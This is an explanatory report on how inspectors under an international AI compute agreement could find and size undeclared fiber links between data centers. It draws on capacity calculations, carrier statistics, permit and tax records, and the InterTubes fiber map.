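# Verifying High-Capacity Fiber Links Between AI Compute Sites

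## Links between AI sites and why an agreement would need to find them

High-capacity fiber links are optical cables that carry data between data centers fast enough for the chips at both ends to share one computing job. Companies that train large AI models build them because a single site often lacks the electricity or land for all the chips they want to use. These links make it harder for governments to limit the size of AI training runs by limiting the size of data centers.

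Suppose an agreement requires each country to report the location and computing power of its AI data centers, and caps the computing power of each one. A data center reported this way is a declared site. If several sites that each obey the cap can work together as one machine, the cap does not limit the size of a training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could use 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. They assumed, for illustration, that the split would add 30% to the cost, and judged that a state set on breaking an agreement could easily pay it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call dividing a run to escape oversight "compute structuring". They also point out that developers already train across several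 sites for ordinary commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5.

An agreement with per-site caps would therefore need a second declaration, covering the connections between sites. It would also need a way to detect undeclared links, which are high-capacity connections between declared sites that nobody reported.

Some split runs could do without such a link. Kryś and colleagues describe training methods that cut the traffic between sites, often by a factor of as much as 500, so that ordinary internet connections could in principle carry it. As of mid-2025, the models that startups had trained this way over the internet had around 10 billion parameters and scored below comparable models on benchmarks. A search for fiber would miss such runs. It is meant to find more conventional runs, in which the sites constantly exchange results and need a lot of capacity.

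### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

The best-documented example of that arrangement is Fairwater, Microsoft's family of data centers for AI training. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft announced in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a dedicated network called the AI Wide Area Network (AI WAN) connects it to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, so that the two can train one model together. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft built them so far apart because of where land and power were available. That motive is innocent and common, so links between AI sites will multiply with or without an agreement. Finding one is evidence of cheating only if its owner should have declared it and did not.

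According to the announcement, Microsoft built some of the AI WAN's cables new and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. Laying a cable involves trenches, permits and work crews. For the repurposed cables, that work was done before they had anything to do with AI, so an inspector looking for recent digging along their paths would find none. Microsoft did not say how much of the network falls into each group.

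How closely the two sites work together is less certain than the announcement suggests. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that the company can run a training job with all the sites' computing power combined. Data Center Frontier, in an article written partly with an AI model, describes a looser arrangement in which the main training phase typically stays at one site while later phases and the production of synthetic data go elsewhere. Microsoft also described the connection publicly months before one end of it was fully operational. It brought equipment online in the first Wisconsin building in April 2026 and declared the building fully operational in June (Microsoft 2026).

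Distance is the main technical reason to doubt that far-apart sites can train a model together efficiently. Light in ordinary glass fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes between five and six milliseconds to cover 700 miles (about 1,100 kilometers), and chips that need each other's results sit idle while they wait. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated two data centers training GPT-3 together. Below 10 kilometers, the separation barely slowed training. At 1,000 kilometers, training on H100 chips took about 26 times as long as with the centers side by side. They put the best distance at 10 to 100 kilometers.

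The researchers work for Corning, which makes fiber, and they modeled a scheme in which the sites synchronize after every layer of the model, which becomes far less efficient with distance. An operator with a 700-mile link would presumably synchronize less often. The result can still help an inspector set priorities. Two declared sites 50 kilometers apart deserve more attention than two at opposite ends of a country, although the result doesn't rule out the distant pair.

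### Route miles and fiber miles

Microsoft has published one figure for the size of its AI network, 120,000 miles. This figure helps an inspector very little, for a reason that also applies to nearly all the statistics telecom companies publish.

A strand is one glass fiber. A route mile is a mile of path on the ground, and a fiber mile is a mile of a single strand, so fiber miles equal route miles multiplied by the number of strands along the route. Ten miles of cable with 100 strands make 10 route miles and 1,000 fiber miles. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* specifies that the 120,000 miles are fiber miles across the United States. If all of them ran along one 700-mile route between Atlanta and Wisconsin, there would be about 170 strands, a small part of one modern cable. The same total could also be 24 strands along 5,000 miles of route, or a single 1,728-strand cable less than 70 miles long.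 SiliconANGLE (2025) mistakenly reported the 120,000 miles as cable installed at the Atlanta facility, an error that readers could not have detected from the total alone because it doesn't show where the fiber is.

Microsoft's 120,000 miles are less than a thousandth of the American long-haul total, if an industry estimate is accurate. In *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025), the Fiber Broadband Association, an industry group, estimated that the country has 95,000 route miles and 159 million fiber miles of long-haul fiber. It calculated the second figure by assuming 3.5 carriers on each route, three buried tubes per carrier, cable in 40% of the tubes and 400 strands in each of those, and it acknowledged that exact data do not exist.

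The route-mile figure is no more reliable. The carrier Zayo's *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2026) gives the size of its own network as 133,000 route miles and 15 million fiber miles. One company therefore reports more route miles than the association counts for the whole country, presumably because Zayo includes its city networks and the association counts a path only once however many carriers use it. Comparing such totals from year to year is unlikely to reveal an undeclared link, which would change them far less than the choice of what to count does.

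### The parts of a link

A link is a chain of equipment that begins at the chip cluster, and each part leaves its own kind of trace. In a Fairwater building, each rack holds up to 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and an internal network joins the racks into one cluster.

Data going to another site passes from the cluster to a switch, a device that directs traffic among its ports. These switches can themselves form a large installation. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer of them that joins the company's AI clusters across buildings and regions, with a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions (a petabit is a million gigabits). Meta's ports run at 800 gigabits per second, so each end would need about 20,000 to 60,000 ports. The long-distance switches also need unusually large memory buffers, because a long cable has more data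 in transit at any moment than a short one.

A transceiver then converts the electrical data into light, and another at the far end converts it back. Each transceiver on a long link typically sends one wavelength, a single color of light with its own data channel, and other equipment combines many wavelengths onto one strand. The Fiber Broadband Association gives 400 to 600 gigabits per second as the recent standard for one wavelength over long distances. Traffic usually needs two strands, one for each direction, called a fiber pair. Engineers call a strand lit when equipment is sending light through it and dark otherwise.

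The cable then passes through the wall of the building. In many data centers, outside carriers' cables end in a meet-me room, where technicians connect them to customers' equipment. An operator that occupies a whole building may bring its own cable straight in. Outside, the cable runs through conduit, a buried tube that holds one or more fiber cables. One trench often contains several conduits, some of them empty.

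Light weakens as it travels, so a long route has an amplifier hut, a small roadside shelter with equipment that boosts the signal, about every 50 miles. At that spacing, the path from Atlanta to Wisconsin would have about 13 huts, while a 50-mile link might have none. The association notes that hut sites need electric power and road access and often take up more than an acre. At the far end of the link, the signal passes through the same parts in reverse order: building entry, transceiver, switch and chip cluster.

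### Four kinds of undeclared link

An owner can create such a chain in four ways, which differ greatly in how much of the work happens in public.

The most conspicuous is a newly dug route. Zayo is building a 649-mile underground route from Dallas to El Paso, with a budget of about $92 million. The project formally began in July 2023. By the end of March 2026, Zayo had finished 29% of the network construction and obtained 67% of the rights-of-way, the legal permissions to run cable along roads, railways, pipelines or other land. In the preceding six months, it had completed two crossings of the Union Pacific railroad, won approval for a river crossing and placed its first three amplifier huts. Dozens of outside parties must know about a project like this, but these details are public because a federal grant pays for part of the work and Zayo has to report its progress twice a year. A privately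 financed route would need similar permissions but would not come with such public progress reports.

A customer that leases dark fiber installs its own equipment at the ends of existing strands that belong to someone else. The lease is often an indefeasible right of use, or IRU, a long-term contract for the exclusive use of particular strands. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reported a commercial example from October 2026. WhiteFibre sells two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster, joined by 12 strands of Zayo's dark fiber. It gives the capacity as 136 terabits per second and the round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light in glass. Joining the two sites into one cluster therefore takes only about 620 fiber miles, or about half a percent of Microsoft's published total. The distance between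 them is within the range that Papavasileiou and colleagues found most favorable.

A customer can also leave the fiber strands and most of the equipment to a carrier and buy only a wavelength or some other service. The customer contracts for capacity between two addresses, and the carrier decides which fibers carry the data. Cloud companies sell related products. Microsoft, for example, planned to offer private 400-gigabit ports in some locations from 2026, which customers can combine into connections of several terabits per second to their own buildings or to remote GPU sites. Most evidence of such a purchase is in order systems and invoices.

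The last possibility is that the owner declared a link correctly and later upgraded its capacity by lighting more strands, adding wavelengths or installing faster transceivers. The upgrade makes the declaration false but may not require any change along the route.

Only a newly dug route is certain to leave fresh trenches, and the industry expects to add much of its future fiber without digging new routes. The Fiber Broadband Association forecast that the United States would add 214 million fiber miles between 2024 and 2029. About 109 million of them would go onto existing routes, many through conduit already in the ground, compared with 66 million for connections to new data centers and 38 million for new long-haul routes. Individual carriers have similar plans. Telecom Ramblings' *Zayo Targets 5K Route Miles of New Longhaul Fiber* (2025) listed five entirely new Zayo routes and seven that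 add to routes the company already had.

### Existence, capacity and use

Verifying a link can mean establishing that it exists, measuring how much data it could carry, or showing what its owner uses it for. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

To establish that a link exists, the inspector needs to find a continuous path between two declared sites. A cable leaving the Atlanta site is not enough, because every data center has cables leaving it.

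All data centers exchange some data with the outside world, so an agreement would also have to say how large a connection must be before an owner has to declare it. Inspectors would need to measure how much the link could carry, which depends on the number of strands and the equipment at their ends. It may carry far less on the day they visit. Published capacities for links between AI sites vary widely. In 2025, Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's head of cloud and AI, said that the company's AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second, according to notes on training across clusters kept by Lockwood, a computing researcher. That capacity is about three times WhiteFibre's figure and a fortieth of the lower figure that Meta gives for a pair of regions.

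How a link is used is much harder to determine from the outside. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft would use its connected sites for training, then for generating data, then for inference (running finished models for users). The same fiber and switches serve all three. Meta encrypts the traffic between its long-distance switches, as a careful operator would, so even someone with access to the cable could not read it.

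Researchers have begun working on ways to monitor link use from inside the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device where the data center connects to the outside world. The device would record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared computing jobs account for that traffic. The design needs the operator's cooperation, and it works only if all traffic passes through the device. An undeclared link would bypass it, so verifiers would have to find the links before they could monitor their use.

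Link verification in the narrower sense means finding links and estimating their capacity. Permits, leases, huts and cable entries can all help with this, but they reveal almost nothing about the content of the traffic.

### Searching between known endpoints

Much of the writing on AI verification concerns the harder problem of finding data centers that a country has hidden altogether. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the available methods: inspections of suspect places, information from suppliers of data center equipment, satellite and aerial images (including infrared), and open sources such as news reports and social media posts. With any of these methods, the search is difficult because the building could be anywhere and need not look unusual. Scher and Thiergart calculated that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and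 cited an estimate of around 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They concluded that governments would do better to track the chips from the factory onward than to try to spot the buildings.

An inspector knows where both ends of a link between declared sites are, so the places to search are limited and often few. Twenty sites make 190 possible pairs, and 50 make 1,225. For each pair, the inspector can map the plausible corridors and ask which carriers, railways and road authorities own something along them. Distance helps to rank the pairs.

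Inspectors would have the best chance of finding a link at its ends, because a cable has to enter both buildings whatever route it takes between them, and there are few ways in. According to the Fiber Broadband Association, large operators generally want three or four separate routes out of a data center, often from two different providers. The association's rough model, which assumes that sites and network access points are scattered at random, puts the nearest access point about 20 miles from a new American data center and the third nearest about 37 miles away. An inspector could realistically learn every cable within that radius, but not every cable along 95,000 route miles.

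This advantage depends on a complete list of sites. A cable from a declared site to a hidden one has only one known end, so finding the cable is again partly a problem of finding hidden chips.

Even with a complete list, an inspector will probably have too much fiber to check. A large data center has several cables running out of it for legitimate reasons, and a modern cable can hold 864 or 1,728 strands, while WhiteFibre needed 12. The strands in these cables may run to a carrier's exchange point and from there to almost anywhere, including another declared site. An inspector who knows the endpoints knows which cables to ask about, but must still find out which strands are lit, where each one goes and how much it could carry, all of which can change without any digging.

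## How capacity is added to fiber that is already in the ground

How much data a fiber can carry depends mainly on the transceivers at its two ends, which an owner can add or replace without touching the cable. Even with a complete map of the cables between two declared sites, an inspector would therefore have only a rough idea of how much data the sites can exchange.

Three numbers multiplied together give the capacity of a link:

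*capacity = fiber pairs × wavelengths per pair × data rate per wavelength*

Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) gives typical values. On the links Meta is building between AI sites, each fiber pair carries 64 wavelengths at 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) each, for a total of 51.2 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction. *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (Xenos, 2026) gives the same figures for an AI link with equipment from Ciena, a major supplier.

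Twelve fiber strands, or six pairs, join WhiteFibre's two data centers, so the company's figure of 136 Tbit/s works out to about 23 Tbit/s per pair. Equipment like Meta's would raise the total capacity of the same six pairs to about 307 Tbit/s, with no visible change along the 83-kilometer route.

### The ceiling on a fiber pair

Current long-distance transceivers vary the strength and phase of light in two polarizations at once. Each symbol, the shortest unit of the signal, can take 256 forms and so carries 8 bits. Cisco (2026) lists three generations of plug-in transceiver that share this scheme and differ in speed. The 400-gigabit type sends 60 billion symbols a second, the 800-gigabit type 118 billion and the 1.6-terabit type 240 billion. (Sixty billion times 8 is 480 gigabits; error correction and other overhead use up the difference.)

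The 400-gigabit type is mature, and Meta has chosen the 800-gigabit type for its new AI links. *Ciena WaveLogic 6 Nano Coherent Pluggable Demonstration* (Shami, 2025) reports a reach of more than 1,000 kilometers for one 800-gigabit model. Nokia expects to ship the first samples of a 1.6-terabit plug-in model in mid-2027, according to Cignal AI's *Nokia Launches Suite of Optical Solutions for AI Era Networks* (2026). Ciena already has a larger stand-alone unit that runs at that speed.

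Doubling a signal's data rate by sending twice as many symbols per second does not double the capacity of a strand that is already full, because each signal then takes up about twice as much of the spectrum and only half as many fit. The table shows this for one fiber pair. Its first row follows an example in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the other rows use Xenos's figures. A band is a range of wavelengths. Most links start with the C band, from 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers, and the L band lies next to it.

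| Equipment on one fiber pair | Wavelengths | Rate of each | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in transceivers, one band | 64 | 400 Gbit/s | 25.6 Tbit/s |
| Plug-in transceivers, two bands | 128 | 400 Gbit/s | 51.2 Tbit/s |
| Plug-in transceivers, two bands | 64 | 800 Gbit/s | 51.2 Tbit/s |
| Stand-alone units, two bands | 48 | 1.6 Tbit/s | 76.8 Tbit/s |

Moving a full fiber pair from 400 to 800 gigabits halves the number of transceivers without adding capacity. The 1.6-terabit generation of plug-in transceivers will probably have much the same effect, since it uses the same 8-bit scheme. Ciena's stand-alone units fit more bits into the same spectrum, but even they raise capacity by only 50%. Patel and colleagues calculate a capacity of 121.6 Tbit/s per pair by multiplying 152 wavelengths by 800 gigabits, but only 64 such wavelengths would fit at the spacing in Xenos's slides.

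An inspector who knows how many fiber pairs are lit can use this ceiling to put an upper limit on a link's capacity, at roughly 50 to 80 Tbit/s per pair with 2026 equipment. Of the three numbers in the formula, the count of lit pairs is the most useful to an inspector.

### How much capacity a training run needs

For scale, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) describes a design for one training run spread over 23 data centers in the eastern United States. Each would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs. The model would have 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 36 times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew.

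Every site would keep a full copy of the model, process its share of each batch of training data, and calculate how the parameters should change. The sites would combine these changes before starting the next batch. A batch takes just under five seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, which leaves most of the quarter second for sending data. At 16 bits per parameter, an update to 72 trillion parameters is about 1.15 petabits, and a connection of 6 petabits per second (Pbit/s) between neighboring sites moves it in about 190 milliseconds.

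These sites synchronize once per batch, not after every layer of the model, so distance affects them far less than it did in the simulation by Papavasileiou and colleagues. Epoch AI also cites a test in which Nvidia used a similar method to train a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Carrying six petabits per second takes about 120 fiber pairs at 51.2 Tbit/s each. Epoch AI estimated that installing the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, which together would add less than 1% to the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers. Nearly nine-tenths of the fiber cost is for putting it underground, and the cable itself accounts for only about $32 million. An owner with access to existing conduit or dark fiber would therefore avoid most of the expense.

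The $410 million estimate is almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI's cost table omits transceivers. Each link in the ring would need 7,500 wavelengths with a transceiver at both ends. That is about 345,000 transceivers for the whole ring, so every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver would add $345 million. Even at $10,000 each, the whole network would cost only about 4% as much as the buildings, so expense is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford the sites.

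The 120 fiber pairs in Epoch AI's design would fill only 28% of an 864-strand cable or 14% of a 1,728-strand one.

A smaller model needs far less. At 16 bits per parameter, an update to a one-trillion-parameter model is 16 terabits, which crosses one 51.2 Tbit/s fiber pair in about 0.3 seconds. Two sites can send their updates at the same time, one on each strand. If a batch takes five seconds, as in Epoch AI's design, the exchange adds about 6% to the training time even if the chips sit idle during it. One pair is less than 0.25% of the strands in an 864-strand cable.

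Companies that build these links openly install much more. The 16 to 48 Pbit/s that Meta gives for a pair of regions would take about 310 to 940 fiber pairs, and the upper figure is more than a 1,728-strand cable can hold. Meta says that one of its AI site pairs has twice the capacity of the global backbone it spent ten years building, and that most such links require construction to lay more fiber. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected only about 5 Pbit/s between campuses in one region and 1 Pbit/s between regions, or roughly 100 and 20 fiber pairs.

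An undeclared link on Meta's scale would be hard to assemble from spare fiber. But a link just large enough for a single trillion-parameter training run could fit on two spare strands, and an inspector who looks only for construction would miss it. The low-communication methods that Kryś and colleagues describe need far less bandwidth still, so finding large links constrains tightly synchronized training the most.

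### How much fiber and conduit lies idle

The United States often has a lot of fiber already buried between two sites, which can spare an owner from digging. Much of the country's unlit cable dates from the telecom boom of the 1990s and was never connected to anything, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*. Carriers have since kept laying more fiber than they need because digging the trench costs much more than the fiber itself. Patel and colleagues found in 2024 that most American metropolitan areas still had abundant unlit fiber, but they mention cities abroad where large cloud companies may get only two to four pairs. An inspector in such a city would have fewer strands to account for, though even two pairs could carry about 100 Tbit/s.

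Empty conduit is harder to measure. If the Fiber Broadband Association's 40% figure for occupied long-haul conduit is right, almost 600,000 miles of American conduit are empty, but that estimate is not reliable for a particular route. Under the association's forecast, carriers would need little of the space. Putting 1,728-strand cable into another 4% of the conduit would add about 69 million fiber miles by 2029, and replacing old cable in a further 3% would add about 40 million.

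Some routes are well known to have spare conduit. The carrier Level 3 laid as many as a dozen conduits side by side around 2000, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025). Lumen now owns these conduits and is filling them with fiber as part of a plan to add 34 million intercity fiber miles by the end of 2028. It has also acquired long-term rights to conduit on 55 more routes.

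AI companies are buying a lot of this existing capacity. Uniti, a carrier that is strong in smaller American cities, gets close to 80% of its business with the largest cloud companies by selling access to infrastructure it has already built, according to its chief executive (Fierce Network, *Uniti’s wholesale fiber transport booms, but fiber broadband suffers ARPU decline*, 2026). The supply of unused fiber may be shrinking, since Zayo, another carrier, reported that demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled between 2024 and 2025. Carriers have an interest in making fiber sound both available and sought after, and these figures don't show how many dark strands remain on a given route, which an inspector would need to know.

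### What each upgrade leaves behind

An owner can add capacity without digging a new trench by adding wavelengths, fitting faster transceivers, opening another band, lighting spare strands or pulling new cable through empty conduit. With each option in this list, more of the work shifts from inside the buildings to the roadside, and the evidence becomes easier to find.

Adding wavelengths is routine. Patel and colleagues describe how many operators light a few wavelengths in the C band, add more as demand grows and eventually move into the L band. A technician adds each wavelength by plugging in a transceiver at both ends. An inspector in the equipment room could count the transceivers, but they take up less and less space. Meta's older design used separate boxes that drew up to 2 kilowatts for every 4.8 to 6.4 Tbit/s, and one rack could serve one fiber pair. With the newer transceivers,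 which plug directly into the router, one rack serves four pairs. Each transceiver adds 10 to 15 watts, so a full set of 64 adds less than a kilowatt at each end. An electricity meter would not reveal that increase in a building that may draw hundreds of megawatts.

The paper evidence consists of purchase orders, maintenance logs and the router's inventory of what is plugged into it. When a customer buys wavelengths from a carrier, the main record is the carrier's order. Such orders are common. Lightwave's *Uniti takes a unique, targeted market wavelength approach* quotes Uniti's chief executive as saying that wavelengths and other lit capacity made up more than half of the company's new bookings in the second quarter of 2026. One data center provider bought a package of 20 Tbit/s. An inspector with access to carriers' order systems could find a purchase like that in minutes, but would probably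 never learn of it otherwise.

Installing faster transceivers produces the same records and leaves old devices that the owner has to store, sell or reuse. Cloud companies increasingly buy the equipment along the line separately from the equipment at its ends, so that they can upgrade the ends alone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. However, Andrew Dugan, Lumen's chief technology officer, said in Fierce Network's *Lumen beefs up long-haul network with 6M miles of fresh fiber* that some fast transceivers reach materially farther on new fiber than on old. An owner with an old cable on a long route may therefore have to replace the cable too, which is much harder to do unobserved.

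Carriers also routinely add large amounts of capacity inside their own networks. Lumen reported in September 2025 that it had added more than 5.9 Pbit/s across its network that year. An inspector who treated every burst of new capacity as suspicious would spend most of their time investigating ordinary upgrades.

Opening the L band can nearly double the capacity of a fiber pair, and the work can leave more evidence on a long link than on a short one. Using both bands requires suitable amplifiers and equipment to combine the wavelengths. Meta's design needs no amplifiers along the route for links up to about 150 kilometers, so all the equipment on those links is at the ends. On longer links, crews have to visit every amplifier hut unless the owner installed equipment for both bands at the start. Their work orders and access logs would show which route they worked on and on which days.

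Lighting spare strands also happens mostly indoors, but Britain has an unusual paper record of it because the country taxes fiber as property once an operator uses it. Under the Valuation Office Agency's *Telecommunications fixed line networks*, the manual for assessors in England and Wales, officials ask operators for the start and end of each route, its length, the number of lit strands, the date the fiber was first lit and the terms of any lease. Whoever lights a strand normally owes the tax, even on fiber leased from another company, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2006. Lighting more strands counts as a material change and requires a new valuation. For a company that leases dark fiber between two data centers, this information is close to what an AI agreement would require it to declare.

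However, the tax record has gaps. The agency considers it impractical to inspect buried fiber and relies on what operators report. Fiber that has never been connected is exempt, so the returns are a poor guide to spare strands. When a carrier lights the fiber and sells a service over it, the carrier usually owes the tax, and the returns need not list the customer.

Adding wavelengths does not affect the tax bill either. SAA's *Valuation of Fixed-Line Telecommunications Networks* (2017), the equivalent guidance for Scotland, explains that the equipment that combines wavelengths is exempt and that the taxable value of a trunk route between cities stops rising at six lit strands. On networks longer than 1,000 kilometers, the value was £250 per kilometer with two lit strands, £340 with four and £394 with six or more. The value is capped because a modern operator can add wavelengths instead of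 strands. Six strands make three pairs, which can carry about 154 Tbit/s with Meta's equipment.

Some of these details may have changed, because ISPreview's *Full Fibre UK Broadband Networks Face Sharp Fibre Tax Hike* (2026) noted in April that the agency had apparently not yet updated its manual for that month's revaluation. The records would still be worth requesting. An owner who hid a link from AI inspectors could also leave it off the tax return, but would then be deceiving two authorities that can compare their files.

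Pulling cable through empty conduit is the most visible of these upgrades, because crews must bring in reels of cable, open the access points along the route and feed the cable through. According to Dugan, Lumen replaced 96-strand cables with cables of 216 to 512 strands along about 24,000 route miles, and using existing conduit made the work faster and easier than digging. Denser cable has since raised strand counts. Corning's chief executive said in 2024 that its newest design would let Lumen fit two to four times as much fiber into the same conduit, as Optics and Photonics News' *Lumen, Corning Strike Fiber Supply Deal* reported. During part of 2025, Lumen added 2.2 million fiber miles along 2,500 route miles, an average of about 880 strands.

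A crew at work on such a route is therefore weak evidence of an undeclared link. The cable may serve dozens of customers, and the crew is unlikely to know who will light which strands. But the Fiber Broadband Association notes that such work often requires new permits, even where the carrier already has the right-of-way. A road authority or railway may then have a dated record of where the new cable went.

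## Permits, rights-of-way and public works records

Permit files can reveal a link between AI sites before its owner announces it. In October 2024, about a year before Microsoft described its AI WAN, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. He added that some permits already on file showed digging between certain sites, according to Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training*. An inspector with a legal right to request such files should be able to do at least as well, if the link needed permits.

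### The records a new route creates

A company that digs a new route needs permission from nearly everyone whose land, road, railway or river it crosses. The table shows the usual pattern in the United States, though details vary by state.

| Record | Who holds it | What it usually states | When it appears | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easement on private land | County deeds office | Landowner, cable owner, strip of land | Before digging | Yes, sometimes only in person |
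| Railway agreement | The railway | Route, cable owner, terms | Before digging | Rarely, unless a lawsuit exposes it |
| Road permit | State, county or city | Route, owner, conduits, sometimes strands | Weeks or months before digging | Often, online or on request |
| Pole attachment agreement | Owner of the poles | Poles, cable owner | Before crews hang the cable | Usually not |
| Environmental review | Federal or state agency | Route, conduits, water crossings | Often a year or more before digging | Yes |
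| River crossing approval | Federal or state agency | Crossing point, drilling method | Before the crossing | Usually |
| Dig notice | Regional notification center | Place, excavator, dates | Days before digging | Usually not |

Environmental reviews tend to be the earliest and most detailed of these records. For example, Zayo planned an underground route from Prineville, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, and applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for approval of the California section on October 1, 2020, according to the CPUC's *Senate Bill (SB) 156 Exemption Report* (2023). Three years later, Zayo had built large parts of the route in Oregon and Nevada but only one amplifier hut in California, because it was still waiting for the regulator. Anyone reading the California filings would have had at least three years' warning of construction on that section.

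That progress report comes from *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2023) by NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that helped pay for the route. It describes three conduits in a single trench about 36 inches deep, generally 5 to 8 feet from the edge of the road. Three stretches in California have four, five or six conduits. Underground vaults with lids at ground level are spaced every 2,500 to 3,500 feet. The full study, BLM's *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project Environmental Assessment* (2022), includes separate plans for stream crossings, drilling and traffic. An inspector could use these documents to drive to the right road and find the conduit.

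The totals in such documents need checking, however. NTIA expected 144 to 202 vaults along the whole route, enough for only about 96 miles at that spacing, but the CPUC gives the route's length as 433.8 miles. The vault count presumably covers only the federal land in the original study.

A long route creates many overlapping files, and an inspector may need only one of them to learn that the route exists. Vero Fiber Networks' 450-mile line from Reno to Las Vegas needed approvals from the Forest Service, the Bureau of Reclamation, the state of Nevada and three district offices of the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), according to Compute Law Blog's *Long haul and middle mile fiber for AI data centers*. The BLM published the builder's name and the counties along the path when it first asked for public comments. When Vero later changed its plans, the BLM's decision named the planned sites of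 new amplifier huts.

Federal agencies must decide on such applications within 270 days, but Compute Law Blog notes that environmental reviews often take longer. Data Center Frontier's *AI Puts Fiber on the Critical Path* reports that approvals for fiber routes often take a year or more. Reviews this thorough exist mainly where a route crosses federal land or uses federal money, so they cover the American West, where the federal government owns much of the land, better than the area between Atlanta and Wisconsin.

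Road permits are shorter, but they can include the number of strands. In August 2019, Net-Lec applied to lay fiber along state highways in Wisconsin, and the state approved the work that autumn. WisDOT's *Special Supplemental Permit Provisions*, which is online, gives the owner's address, the planned dates and the location, with construction drawings attached. Net-Lec planned two conduits, one of them holding a 96-strand cable, and would hang the cable on an electric company's poles where it ran overhead. An inspector could use the strand count to work out an upper limit on the cable's capacity. Ninety-six strands make 48 pairs, which could carry almost 2.5 Pbit/s with the equipment Meta uses.

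The current version of the form, WisDOT's *Application/Permit to Construct, Operate and Maintain Utility Facilities on Highway Right-of-Way* (2023), has fields for the owner, the number of fibers and the construction method, but none for customers, so it does not show who will use the strands. Officials can tick a box for a "private utility", meaning one whose ownership or use is not public. Permits with that box ticked might be a sensible place to start looking for a company's own network. A permit ends when the cable's ownership changes, and the new owner has to apply for another, so a sale should leave a record. A lease of a few strands does not change the cable's ownership and presumably requires no new permit.

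Dig notices give the best evidence of when construction starts. Wisconsin requires excavators to notify a central hotline at least three working days before they dig, so that the owners of nearby pipes and cables can mark them. WisDOT also requires permit holders to put their permit number on the notice, which would let an inspector match the notice to the permit. Hotlines normally pass notices to the affected utilities and do not publish them. If an agreement gave inspectors access, they could watch for notices along the corridors between declared sites, but they would need to filter out a lot of ordinary work. For example, in Mount Pleasant, the Wisconsin village that hosts Microsoft's Fairwater site, crews spent much of 2025 installing household broadband one neighborhood at a time, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Metronet Utility Project FAQ* (2025).

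### The InterTubes map

Researchers spent four years mapping American long-haul fiber from public sources (GCN, 2015), and their map is the main test of how much these records can reveal. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) counted a route as long-haul if it ran at least 30 miles, connected population centers of at least 100,000 people or had at least two providers on it.

InterTubes mapped long-haul fiber in the US in four steps. It started with the published maps of nine providers that showed exactly where the cables ran, which gave 512 conduits. It then checked these routes against public records such as right-of-way filings, environmental statements and IRU contracts, which also showed where several providers used the same path. Third, it added eleven providers whose maps showed only which cities they connected, and tentatively placed each connection along the nearest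 road or railway. Finally, it used public records to confirm or correct those placements. Because there are only a few possible rights-of-way between two cities, ruling out the others was sometimes enough to identify the route.

The route from Los Angeles to San Francisco shows how the last step worked. Sprint's map had detailed information on the places it served, but not on the paths between them. The researchers searched online for the names of the two cities, Sprint and AT&T, along with "fiber" and "IRU". They found a filing with a government agency showing that Sprint and AT&T shared the route with CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon. It also listed conduits that CenturyLink and Verizon shared on other routes, including Houston to Dallas and Denver to El Paso.

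Some of the evidence came from less obvious sources, such as a project update for the city council of Urbana, Illinois, that included photographs of AT&T's and Comcast's fiber. For railways, the researchers used a website about class-action settlements with people who owned land beside or under the tracks, where Sprint, Level 3 and others had installed cable. The litigation made public information that would normally stay hidden in private agreements with railways.

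The finished map has 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. A link is one provider's connection, and a single conduit can hold many links. Of the conduits, 89.67% had at least two of the 20 providers, 53.5% had at least four, and twelve conduits had more than 17. The 89.67% figure may slightly overstate sharing across all American fiber, since a short route could get onto the map by having two users.

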